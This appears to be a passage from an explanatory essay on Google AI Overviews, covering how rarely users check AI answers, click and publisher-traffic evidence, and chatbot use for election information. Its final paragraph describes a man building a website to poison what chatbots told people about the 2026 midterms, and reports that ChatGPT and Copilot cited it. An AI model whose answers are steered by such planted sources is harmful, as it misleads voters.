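People seldom check AI Overviews, even if they tell surveys that they do. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* cites Pew's 2025 research, which found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of searches without an AI Overview and in 8% of searches with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary just 1% of the time. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), the reporter admitted to usually trusting the AI's answers, despite a boyfriend's pleas to "actually Google it".

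The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people stop checking. Whether it is depends on how much less they check. If users caught 95% of the worse system's errors, 2.5% of its answers would mislead them, compared with 5% for the better system if they checked nothing. But if they caught only half of the worse system's errors, 25% of its answers would mislead them, and the better system would be much safer.

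Pew's comparison doesn't prove that AI Overviews caused the drop in clicks, because the searches that show them differ from those that don't. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) addresses this problem with a field experiment. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, AI Overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users did not report greater satisfaction. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it is much better evidence of causation than the traffic figures publishers usually cite.

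Those figures are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. CNN's referrals from Google fell 27.9% between May 2024 and May 2025, and Fox News's fell 23.9%, but The Dispatch noted an argument that the decline began in 2022, when Google started to favor writers with direct experience of a subject. Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for losing 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D, which shut down after its traffic fell 90%. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, so a lost visit usually meant lost income. Google's own advertisements still appeared beside the summaries.

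Google has said since 2024 that the remaining clicks are "higher quality", because people stay longer on the pages they visit. In *Even If You Hate AI, You Will Use Google AI Search*, Google's Liz Reid insisted that people often click through from the AI answer, but when the interviewer asked how many do, she said Google doesn't share that data. Outsiders therefore can't check her claim, and the experiment's results on the number of clicks suggest otherwise. Reid also predicted that generic websites would suffer while original reporting would still find an audience.

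Chatbots take some searches away from Google. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that 42% of these users use them to search for information, which would be about a fifth of adults. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, gave the same 42% as a share of all adults, which would be twice as many people. Far fewer Americans, 8%, said they were using AI to learn about the 2026 midterms, according to Novak (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote*.

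Even so, during the midterms one man deliberately created a version of the rocks problem. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build a website, the Ballot Brief, to influence what chatbots told people about the election. In tests by The Washington Post that Werdmuller quotes, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.
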